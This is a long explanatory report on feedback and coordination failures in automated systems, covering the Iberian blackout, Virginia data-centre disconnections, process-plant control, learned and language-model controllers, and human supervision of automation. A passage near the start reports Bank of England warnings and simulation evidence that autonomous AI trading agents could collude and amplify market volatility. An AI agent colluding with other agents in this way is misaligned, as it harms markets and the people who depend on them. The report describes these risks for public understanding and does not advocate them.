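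Officials' concern grew during 2026. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, had raised the possible dangers of AI models in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* In October 2025 he told members of Parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, though herding was among the things to watch (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. This is compatible with his earlier statement, which described current use rather than what agents could do. Of these dangers, collusion has the clearest support from simulations, while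 the evidence on volatility depends heavily on the models, the prompts and the information they share.

The committee as a whole took a similar position two weeks later. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee thought the use of agents in the most important financial functions was still limited, and wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, had also warned that AI could amplify volatility.

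The committee is also concerned about agents used by customers outside trading firms. If many customers let agents manage their savings, the agents could move deposits and investments between institutions much faster than people do, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond to a shortage of cash. Each agent might be doing exactly what its owner asked, such as finding a better interest rate or leaving a bank that looks weak.

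## Power grids and automatic disconnection

Power grids have long relied on devices that are much simpler than AI agents but can also protect one owner in ways that harm everyone else. A protective relay disconnects one generator, transformer or building when the voltage there becomes dangerous, and the rest of the grid has to adjust. On 28 April 2025 a chain of these disconnections blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal in about 90 seconds. In Northern Virginia, large groups of data centres have repeatedly disconnected at the same moment without causing a blackout.

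### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the push that moves current through a wire. Spain's main transmission lines run at about 400,000 volts, or 400 kV. Excessive voltage can damage equipment, so generators and transformers have protection devices that disconnect them automatically when voltage rises too high. A grid's frequency is nearly the same everywhere, but its voltage varies from place to place, so operators need ways to control it locally.

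Those means work by adding or removing reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, some energy moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of lines and machines without doing useful work. By convention, equipment that stores energy in electric fields generates reactive power and equipment that stores it in magnetic fields absorbs it, according to *Future-Proofing GB's Power System* by NESO, the British grid operator. A surplus raises the voltage nearby, and a shortage lowers it.

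A transmission line both generates and absorbs reactive power. Bialek (2026) points out in *Iberian blackout* that the amount a line generates hardly changes, while the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. Suppose a line generates 60 units and absorbs 100 when it carries a heavy current, taking a net 40 units out of the grid. At half the current it still generates 60 but absorbs only 25, so it adds 35. Lightly loaded lines therefore raise the voltage.

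Large conventional power stations use negative feedback: their regulators measure the voltage and continuously adjust how much reactive power the generator supplies or absorbs. A shunt reactor is a cruder tool, a big coil that absorbs a block of reactive power whenever it is connected. Wind and solar plants feed the grid through inverters, electronic converters that can also respond to voltage. But Spanish rules had these plants run at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in constant proportion to the electricity they produced. This is an open loop with respect to voltage, because the rule doesn't use a voltage measurement.

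### How one trip causes the next

When a solar plant of this kind trips on high voltage, it protects its own equipment but stops absorbing reactive power. The lines that carried its electricity then carry less current, so they absorb less reactive power too. Both changes raise the voltage for the plants still connected.

Whether another plant trips depends on how much the voltage rises and on the next plant's limit. Suppose five plants are set to trip at 436, 437, 438, 439 and 440 kV, and a disturbance pushes the voltage to 436 kV.

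| Rise caused by each trip | Voltage | Plants lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kV | 436, then 436.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 kV | 436, 437.5, 439, 442, 443.5 | 5 |

Every relay works correctly in both cases. The owner of a single plant can't tell which case applies, because that depends on the state of the lines and limits other owners chose.

### The oscillations before the blackout

A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated the Spanish and Portuguese blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found no single cause. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the blackout was the first in continental Europe to involve a cascade of disconnections with rising voltage.

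It was a mild, sunny Monday, and Spain was exporting about 5 GW of electricity. According to Bialek, wind and solar supplied about 70% of Spanish generation. Only ten conventional plants were providing continuous voltage control, and few of them were in the south, where much of the solar power came from.

The power flowing through the grid oscillated twice in the half hour before the collapse. The first oscillation started at 12:03 p.m. and lasted about five minutes, with one swing every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced it to inverters in southern Spain, and Bialek attributes it to faulty controls at one solar plant. The second began at 12:19 and lasted three minutes, with one swing about every five seconds. Generators in Spain and Portugal moved against those in eastern Europe, a pattern European operators knew well.

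The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol. They cut exports to France and reconnected internal lines, including ten 400 kV lines by Bialek's count. This spread less power over more lines. Voltage had also dipped during the oscillations, so the Spanish operator disconnected some shunt reactors. The oscillations died away, but each of these measures raised the voltage.

Nobody had made an obvious mistake by this point. At 12:32 the voltage was below 420 kV, within the normal range. But the lines were lightly loaded, and some of the equipment that absorbs a surplus was now off.

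### Ninety seconds

Most of the times and amounts below come from *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the trade magazine POWER's account of the 472-page report. The time of the final collapse comes from Digital Substation.

| Local time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as large wind and solar plants reduce their output | About 500 MW |
| Next minute | Small wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
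| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | – |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | – |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects | – |
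| 12:33:29 | Blackout is complete | Everything |

The voltage rise began with plants that were still connected. As they cut their output, they also absorbed less reactive power. Rooftop solar panels then began to switch off automatically, so homes drew more power from the grid and demand from local networks rose by about 317 MW. The Badajoz trips came 19 seconds after the Granada trip, but the next group followed within about a second.

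According to Bialek, the early trips happened while the main transmission voltage was still below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. That high limit was part of the problem. The normal limit elsewhere in Europe is 420 kV, and Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The rules therefore left a margin of at most 5 kV between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which generators were allowed to disconnect.

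Some plants did not provide even that margin. The panel found protection limits set below the required level, and relays that tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a spike pass. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips broke the applicable requirements. The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for only 16 seconds. An extract from the report in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026) explains that European rules for classifying incidents count a high voltage only after 30 seconds, so formally Spain had no overvoltage violation that day.

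The last automatic defence probably made things worse, because it was designed for a shortage of power and the grid had a surplus of reactive power. When generation is lost, frequency falls, and relays disconnect blocks of customers to bring demand back into balance. The relays did this as designed at 12:33:19, but the disconnected customers no longer drew current through the lines, so the voltage rose further.

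Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW. More than 50 million people were without electricity for up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 hours in parts of Spain.

### Slow reactors and fast trips

At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. The rest could have absorbed some of the surplus, but staff had to decide which reactors to use and switch them by hand. They had 76 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the Badajoz trips, and the voltage still looked acceptable for most of that time. This manual control was a negative feedback loop, but its delay was longer than the time available.

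The automatic trips acted within seconds or less, and they harmed the grid as a whole. A faster automatic response from the reactors would probably have helped, but so would slower or less sensitive trips at the power plants, so the blackout is poor evidence for any general view of automation. In the panel's simulations, a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

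The panel recommended that grid operators control shunt reactors automatically and check the protection settings of power plants, that generators respond to voltage wherever possible, and that Spain keep to the European range of 380 to 420 kV. The panel cannot enforce these recommendations.

Automatic switching already works elsewhere. EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, reports in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that France's grid operator uses it on about half of its reactors (which absorb reactive power) and capacitors (which generate it). In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds and 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession. The voltage briefly went too low and too high, but the grid held. EPRI warns, however, that a poorly designed scheme can switch too often or leave the voltage at the wrong level. Reactors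 come in large blocks, so several controllers responding to the same high voltage could overcorrect together.

Operators had much more time to act earlier in the day. Around 10:30 the voltage rose so high that some large electricity users disconnected. In recordings of control-room calls reviewed by EPRI, the Spanish operator's staff discussed a shortage of voltage-controlling plants in the south. They mentioned the merit order, the market's ranking of plants by price, as an obstacle to bringing more online. It is unclear from the recordings whether they thought they had the authority to override it. EPRI notes that many operators abroad start hydroelectric plants in such conditions, because these start quickly and steady the voltage. Control-room staff instead made more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. The cascade at 12:33 was too fast for any operator to stop, but a decision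 at 11:00 to pay another power station to run might have prevented it.

### The dispute over responsibility

The panel's remit did not include assigning liability, and the companies involved blame different things. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, says that its reactors and capacitors worked correctly but could not replace the continuous voltage control that certain generators were supposed to provide. EPRI's review gives more weight to problems on the grid operator's side, such as the lack of automatic switching and the small number of suitable plants online. Two large electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review.

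Both sides have a stake in the dispute, but their claims are compatible, and the panel's findings give each some support. Spanish rules required generators to deliver the required reactive power at least 75% of the time, and several large conventional generators did not. The rules set no response time, and generators that fell short paid no penalty. EPRI questions whether the panel's calculation allowed for technical limits at nuclear plants. Bialek reports that in April 2026 Spain's regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" infringements and against power companies for alleged "serious" ones.

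Politicians argued about the energy sources themselves. The Citizen's *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) describes doubts about Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close nuclear plants, but the government rejected these as explanations for the blackout. Portugal also has a large share of wind and solar power, but it requires the plants to help control voltage automatically, and no Portuguese generator disconnected until the Spanish cascade was well under way. Portugal also had a lower voltage ceiling, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the voltage-control requirement. It does suggest that control settings mattered more than the use of solar power. Red Eléctrica has since begun to authorise renewable plants to control voltage.

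### Data centres that disconnect together

Customers can start the same process by disconnecting from the grid. When they do, less current flows, the lines absorb less reactive power, and the voltage rises. Data centres are especially likely to disconnect because a brief dip in voltage can interrupt their computers and most have batteries and generators on site.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia. Relays disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, which is standard practice because many faults clear by themselves. This one did not, so each attempt caused another short circuit. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, lists six faults in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but each cut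 the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. The grid's own equipment disconnected none of them. Most of the loss came from a setting that counts voltage dips. Typically, if a data centre detects three within a minute, it moves to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. The dips that evening came at these times:

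| Dip | Seconds after the first | Count within a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 2 |

At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of data-centre load disconnected from the grid and did not return for hours. The rules for how often the line's relays retried and how many dips the data centres tolerated were each reasonable. If each pair of attempts had started more than a minute after the previous pair, the data centres' dip count would never have reached three.

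The event did little harm. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 cycles a second and settled within about four minutes. Voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitors. NERC was more concerned about the effects of a larger loss of load, and about load returning suddenly. If staff at dozens of sites reconnected at once, they could cause a second disturbance. Manual reconnection is therefore safer only if staff coordinate it with the grid operator.

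A larger loss of demand came two years later. On the morning of 22 July 2026, another 230 kV line failed in Northern Virginia, and 2,970 MW of data centres switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of 1,099 MW to disconnect, according to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states. The same feedback had occurred in Iberia, but with generators disconnecting instead of consumers. In Virginia the disconnections stopped after the second wave, with total demand down by about 3,800 MW. Operators cut generation to match, and PJM was back within its limits in nine minutes.

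Similar settings help explain why so many sites act at once. Shalin Savalia, who works on data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that companies copied the same reference designs from campus to campus. A site loses almost nothing by switching to batteries unnecessarily, but an interruption to its computers is expensive, so each owner has good reason to choose a sensitive setting. Savalia argues that no individual setting was wrong, but that nobody had coordinated them.

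### Rules for large electricity users

NERC's review, published in January 2025, advised grid operators to study how much demand a single fault could remove and to consider this when timing reconnection attempts. NERC followed it with a formal recommendation on large loads, with full responses due by January 2026, according to Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*. That month, NERC (2026) announced a second review, which found that cryptocurrency mines also reduce demand during faults that the grid has handled correctly.

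Large disconnections continued despite the advice. Savalia cites NERC's count of two data-centre disconnections above 1,000 MW in 2025. In May 2026 NERC issued a stronger alert and asked grid planners to collect data centres' protection settings, but its mandatory standards still did not cover data centres. In July, six days before the largest Virginia event, the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for them by the end of the year.

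The resulting standards passed their final industry ballot in October. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that they would cover computing sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above. NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). But PJM expected this first phase to leave out the most relevant requirement, which is how deep and how long a voltage dip a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting. NERC plans to add that requirement in 2027.

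On 16 November, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve its own requirements for sites of 50 MW or more to stay connected through such disturbances. They would take effect on 16 January 2027, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply. PJM says the requirements would have reduced the effects of the July event. Texas has had comparable rules since August. Older sites may find it difficult to comply. Savalia expects that some installed equipment can't meet such requirements at all and that some design changes will take years. PJM already supplies about 10 GW of these large computing sites and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030.

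## Factories and process plants

Power plant owners in Spain chose many of their settings without knowing one another's, as did data centre owners in Virginia. A refinery or chemical works usually has one owner, who could in principle coordinate every control loop on the site, but the number of loops makes this difficult. Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, put the number at 500 to 5,000 per plant, with one control engineer for every 200 to 400 loops. Both worked for Honeywell, which makes control equipment, and their data run up to 2000.

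### The standard controller

At a typical site in Honeywell's survey of 11,600 controllers, about 97% used the same rule, known as PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, credits the idea to Nicolas Minorsky in 1922. The controller adds up three terms, which depend on the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing:

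u(t) = P × e(t) + I × ∫₀ᵗ e(s) ds + D × de(t)/dt

Here u is the output, such as how far to open a cooling valve; e is the error; and P, I and D are gains that an engineer sets. Suppose a reactor is 4 °C too hot, its errors since start-up add up to 60 degree-minutes, and it is cooling by 2 °C a minute. With gains of 2, 0.5 and 3, the valve opens to 8 + 30 − 6, or 32%.

The first term alone would leave the reactor too hot. If the reaction needs the valve 30% open, a gain of 2 opens it that far only when the error is 15 °C. The second term grows until the error is gone and then holds the valve in place. The third reduces the valve opening when the temperature is falling quickly, which limits overshoot, but it also amplifies measurement noise.

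The accumulated error can itself cause problems. If the valve is fully open and the reactor is still too hot, the sum keeps growing, and the controller later holds the valve open for too long. Engineers usually cap the sum for this reason. A sticking valve causes a similar problem on a smaller scale. The sum grows until the controller pushes hard enough to overcome the friction, the valve jumps too far, and the same thing happens in the other direction.

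Changing a controller's gains seldom fixes a sticking valve. Desborough and Miller describe a plant where an environmental team tightened the packing around leaky valves to stop gas escaping. This made the valves stick, and weeks later operators complained that the control loops were sluggish and oscillating. The control engineer had a technician loosen the packing, which fixed the loops but brought back the leaks that the environmental team was measuring.

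### How an oscillation spreads

Control loops in a plant affect one another through the heat and material they share. Many plants save fuel by using the hot product of one unit to warm the material entering another, so a temperature swing in the first unit disturbs the second. Plants also send unreacted material back to the start of the process, which can carry a disturbance back with it.

A storage tank between two units can absorb swings in flow, but only if its controller lets the level move. For example, the flow into a tank might swing by 10 cubic metres an hour either side of 100, once an hour. A controller that holds the level steady passes the whole swing to the next unit. If it holds the outflow steady instead, the next unit sees no swing, and the tank's contents rise and fall by 10/(2π), or about 1.6 cubic metres, either side of their average. An engineer who judged the controller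 only by how well it held the level at its target would pick the worse setting.

When several control loops oscillate together, the source is hard to find. ABB, another equipment maker, lists bad controller settings, valve friction, failing equipment and outside disturbances among the causes. A columnist in Process Industry Informer has often seen engineers correct loops that only showed the symptoms and overlook the loop at fault.

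### How many loops work properly

Desborough and Miller also report on a larger sample of 26,000 PID controllers from many process industries, with data from roughly 1998 to 2000. They rated 16% excellent, 16% acceptable, 22% fair and 10% poor. The remaining 36% were effectively open loops, because operators had switched them to manual or because their output was stuck at a limit for more than 30% of the data.

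Some of those loops were idle for good reason, such as a bypass that the plant uses only during start-up. Honeywell also sells services for finding bad loops, so it had an interest in the result. But an executive at another company had earlier also estimated that 30% of loops were in manual. ISA, the automation engineers' society, traces that estimate to projects at hundreds of plants. Both figures are more than 25 years old and may not describe modern plants.

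Operators often have sound reasons for switching a loop to manual. AIChE, the US chemical engineers' institute, advises engineers to look for loops in manual first, since operators soon lose patience with a controller that works badly. But manual control takes up the operator's time. In one scenario from Desborough and Miller, a night operator raises a controller's gain to suit cool weather and high output. The day operator, who doesn't know about the change, gets repeated alarms, switches the loop to manual and spends the rest of the shift adjusting it by hand. The operators' interventions contribute to the instability, although each is sensible given what that operator knows.

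### Why the safety system is separate

A rough calculation shows why plants keep the safety instrumented system separate from the ordinary controls. Suppose the ordinary controls fail dangerously once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond once in every hundred times it is needed. If the two failures are independent, they happen together about once in 1,000 years. But suppose the systems share a sensor, and that sensor causes one in twenty of the control failures. The safety system also fails in all of those cases, so the combined failure happens about once in 170 years.

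If the controller and the shutdown system share software, one faulty update can disable both. Shared assumptions are harder to spot. If engineers use the same simulator to design the controller and choose the shutdown limits, an error in the simulator affects both systems, even if they share no wiring.

Separate safety equipment also needs its own checks. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, a tank's level gauge stuck while petrol was flowing in. An independent switch should have cut off the flow, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded.

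### When the controller is learned

At any moment, an engineer can see how much each of a PID controller's three terms contributes to its output. A learned controller gets its rule from plant data or practice in simulation. It can combine many measurements and balance conflicting goals, such as purity and energy use, but its rule is much harder to inspect.

One problem is drift, in which the plant changes after the controller is trained. Suppose scale builds up in a cooler until the same valve opening removes 20% less heat. A PID controller adds up the temperature error over time and opens the valve further until the temperature is right again. A learned controller that goes straight from measurements to valve positions may keep choosing the opening that used to work, unless its designers gave it a record of past errors or retrain it.

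Conditions absent from the training data are another problem. Evonik, a German chemicals company, notes that operating records cover only a fraction of the states a plant can be in, and that some states have never occurred. Its Oxeno business therefore trained its models on more than a million simulated states. The simulated data extends the models' range, but only to conditions the simulator represents correctly.

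Operators may also be unable to follow a learned controller's decisions. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, a 2026 paper on cooling supercomputers, predicts that operators will be reluctant to trust an opaque program. This reluctance is reasonable, because an operator who can't follow a decision can't tell whether it is clever or faulty until the measurements change, which may take an hour in a slow process.

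### Google's cooling system

In 2016, Google began using a program that recommended cooling settings for its data centres, and operators applied them. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators found this too much work and asked whether the program could apply the settings itself. Google then closed the loop with a new system that read thousands of sensors every five minutes, used neural networks to predict how different actions would affect energy use and temperatures, and sent the best permitted action to the site.

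The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It checked the rest against limits that operators had set, and the local controls checked them again before carrying them out. Operators could return to the old rules at any time. Google also confined the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. People often cite the system as an early success for reinforcement learning, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as one because no public primary source confirms the method.

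### Thirty-five days at a chemical plant

Yokogawa tested reinforcement learning on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at a Japanese plant that belonged to JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). A change in the weather could disrupt both the liquid level and the use of waste heat.

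The engineers trained the controller on a simulator and checked what it would have done during past problems. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The controller then ran the valves itself for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. At their old pace, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. They never had to take over, and all of the product met its specification. Fixed rules limited the controller's actions, the existing alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed on, and operators could switch it off.

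*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for data-centre liquid cooling, proposes a similar sequence with a stage called shadow mode, in which the program calculates actions from live data and the plant logs them without carrying them out. Shadow mode is safe and catches many bad decisions, but because the loop stays open, it can't reveal an oscillation that the program would cause. At ENEOS, operators typed in their program's settings for six months, which came closer to a real test, although they filtered out settings they disliked.

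After the 35 days, the controller went into regular use. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller had kept working through a seasonal temperature range of about 40 °C and modifications to the plant, without a new model. This is useful evidence about drift, at least for changes of that size. At Yokogawa's customer conference in 2026, an ENEOS manager said the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems. Yokogawa also sponsored the Control Global article that reported this.

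This column's record suggests that removing manual control of the valve is not enough by itself to make a loop unstable. The column is a slow process with firm limits, and operators still watch it, so the result is weak evidence about fast or fully unattended plants. Four years without a serious failure also cannot show that such failures are rare. By a standard statistical rule, that record is still compatible with a rate as high as three failures in four years. Safety engineers often want fewer than one in a hundred years, so the separate safety system has to provide the remaining protection.

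### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced that several learned controllers were running together at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia to remove acid gases from natural gas. The engineers again trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing safety functions. Controllers that are stable alone can become unstable when they run together. Yokogawa describes these as coordinated and reports steadier operation, but it has not reported what happens when operators switch one off.

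At Evonik Oxeno's sites in Marl and Antwerp, software recommends within seconds how to run the plant, but the operator still decides whether to follow the recommendation.

Honeywell wants to automate the control room, including the response to abnormal situations. Borouge, a plastics producer in Abu Dhabi, declared a proof of concept at its Ruwais plant complete in January 2026, according to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026). In June Honeywell (2026) launched the product, Experion Cognition, and its process-automation chief said it "brings autonomous control rooms into production". That claim goes further than the evidence from Ruwais, where Borouge was still planning more work to demonstrate the technology. ChemXplore's *Honeywell launches Experion Cognition for autonomous control rooms at Borouge Ruwais* reports that pilots of a related assistant predicted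 alarms 5 to 10 minutes ahead on average. This could give operators time to act, but the value of the warnings also depends on how often they are wrong.

#### Language models as controllers

Researchers are also testing language models in plant control, mostly for tasks that are slower and less regular than holding a temperature. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a self-described preliminary investigation, treats recovery from a fault as finding a route through a map of permitted plant states. The model proposes a route, and a validator checks it and prompts the model again if the route breaks a rule. For example, the validator would reject a plan to restart a pump while the valve behind it was still shut. The study also compared the models with PID controllers on continuous control.

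Each new attempt adds delay. The rate of correction times the delay must stay below 1.57, so a controller that answers in 10 seconds can safely correct at up to about 16% a second. If the validator rejects two answers and the third arrives after 30 seconds, the limit falls to about 5% a second. These delays matter little for a recovery plan that takes an hour to carry out, but they make a language model a poor replacement for a fast PID loop. *From Detection to Action* (2026) therefore examines whether agents can find effective corrections within a reasonable time and whether they can check them before acting.

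Many of these designs use a digital twin, a running simulation of the plant. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), agents receive events and issue commands through a twin, and extra training on control examples made their commands more accurate. When the same twin informs the agent and checks its plan, both steps rely on the same assumptions, which safety engineers try to avoid. If the twin shows an empty tank as full, the agent may plan for a full tank and the check may approve the plan.

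### How good the savings figures are

The companies' savings figures rest on different comparisons:

| Case | Reported saving | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, 2017–2018 | 12% of energy per unit of cooling at launch, about 30% nine months later | Past performance | Gamble and Gao |
| ENEOS column, first year | 40% of steam | Manual control | Yokogawa |
| Fadhili gas plant, 2025 | 10–15% of steam and of amine (the liquid that absorbs acid gases), about 5% of power | Not stated | Yokogawa |
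| Evonik Oxeno, 2026 | About 6% of steam per unit of product | Not stated | Evonik |

All of these figures come from companies that sell or use the systems, and Yokogawa calls the Fadhili figures initial. A comparison with past performance can't fully separate the controller's effect from those of changes in weather, workload or equipment. The 40% saving at ENEOS is relative to valves that people adjusted by hand, so it doesn't show what AI would save in a plant with well-tuned automatic control.

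A fairer test alternates the old and new controllers under similar conditions. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% from such tests in two buildings, run with the equipment maker Trane. The researchers worked at DeepMind, Google and Trane, so the tests were not independent either, but the method makes the result more convincing than Google's larger figure. An even larger figure, a 40% cut in cooling energy from Google's 2016 recommendations, later drew criticism because nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced it, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). The same paper cites savings of 14–21% from reinforcement learning in a working data centre in 2025.

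### Tesla's Model 3 line

Car factories handle separate parts instead of fluids, and their most common problem with automation is stoppages. In 2018 Tesla was trying to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week on unusually automated lines and was far behind schedule. In its first-quarter letter to shareholders, Tesla (2018) admitted to "adding too much automation too quickly". It brought back manual or partly manual work in parts of the battery module line and the material-handling system, and in two steps of final assembly.

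Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had already conceded in April that "humans are underrated" (Korosec, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*, 2018). In June he told shareholders that one of the biggest mistakes had been to automate tasks that are very easy for people and hard for robots (Fortune, 2018). One example is a robot that laid fibreglass mats on battery packs (Jalopnik, *Tesla Q1 2018 Report*, 2018). People can easily adjust to a soft mat that never lies quite the same way twice.

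The main assembly line also had problems, which Tesla's second-quarter letter attributed to the density of the line and the frequent downtime of its robotic lifters. Tesla had designed the line around hundreds of these lifters, which brought parts to the cars. Suppose a line has 300 lifters and stops whenever one of them does. If each lifter works 99.9% of the time, the line runs 74% of the time. If each works 99.5% of the time, the line runs 22% of the time. Spare parts beside the line, or a worker who could fetch a part by hand, would keep the line running when a lifter stopped, but a densely packed line has little room for either.

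Tesla built another assembly line, laid out like those for its older models, and reached 5,000 cars a week around the end of June. Tesla (2018) said that the two lines had roughly equal costs and quality, which suggests that the extra automation had brought little benefit at this stage. The possible savings were small, because final assembly, excluding parts, made up about 3% of the car's cost. Welding, painting and battery pack assembly stayed highly automated, and Tesla described the return to manual work as temporary. The episode is good evidence that people can keep a line moving when machines are unreliable. It has little bearing on feedback, because the lifters simply stopped and didn't amplify one another's errors.

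### Factories with few or no people

Some factories now run with almost nobody on the floor. *探访“黑灯工厂”* (武 and 洪, 2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, describes visits to two of these "dark factories". At ten in the evening at Shenyang Machine Tool, driverless carts were taking workpieces to more than ten large machining centres, where robot arms clamped them in place. A manager said that one worker used to look after at most one or two machines and loaded them by hand, and that productivity had since risen by 50%. The report includes no account of how the company measured the increase.

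The other site, an ore-processing plant of the steelmaker Ansteel, uses robots for inspection and cleaning, but staff run the whole process from a control centre two kilometres away. They are on the loop, and probably have longer to react than traders do. Fagan (2022), in *On the Loop*, a column in a manufacturing magazine, argues that distance adds risks such as network delays and missing information. A remote operator can't hear a failing bearing or smell a leak, so somebody has to install sensors to detect them, and the operator then depends on the same data as the controller.

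## What happens to the people who supervise automation

The staff who monitor Ansteel's ore plant from two kilometres away probably have a quiet job most nights, but the company depends on them when something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people badly prepared for that moment. Researchers have since tested parts of her argument, with mixed results.

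### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge starts with designers who consider operators unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, which may have little to do with one another. The operator must also check that the automation is working, and take over or call someone more experienced if it isn't.

Checking is hard because people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. If a company installed the computer because it can process more measurements than a person, and faster, nobody can confirm in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the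 results look acceptable.

Taking over manual control requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Bainbridge thought that people first lose their fine control of gain and timing, which determine whether a loop is stable. A former expert who has spent years watching may therefore make the plant oscillate, and then can't tell whether the original fault or the corrections are causing the swings.

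Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't get that time.

A controller can make this worse by compensating for a fault, which hides it from the operator. Suppose scale is slowly clogging a reactor's cooler, and the controller responds by opening the cooling valve two percentage points a day, starting from 40%. The temperature stays on target for 30 days, until the valve is fully open, and then starts to climb. An operator who watches only the temperature doesn't learn of the problem until there is no cooling left to add. The operator then needs more skill than usual, despite having had less practice.

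Many supervisors in 1983 had once run their plants by hand. Bainbridge worried that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of supervisors would not have. People get the least practice when automation is most reliable, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge considered a reliable automatic response essential for failures that develop within seconds, and did not argue for a return to manual control. She wrote that if engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. The paper is an argument supported by examples, and each step of the argument needs to be tested separately.

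### Watching for rare faults

The evidence on monitoring goes back to 1943, when Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes his clock test, in which people watched a pointer move in equal steps around a blank dial for two hours and had to respond whenever it made a jump of double length. They missed about one in six of these jumps in the first half hour and more than one in four after that.

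Bainbridge relied on this research when she wrote that it is "impossible" to keep up effective visual attention to a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. The decline is real, but "impossible" is too strong, because people still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps.

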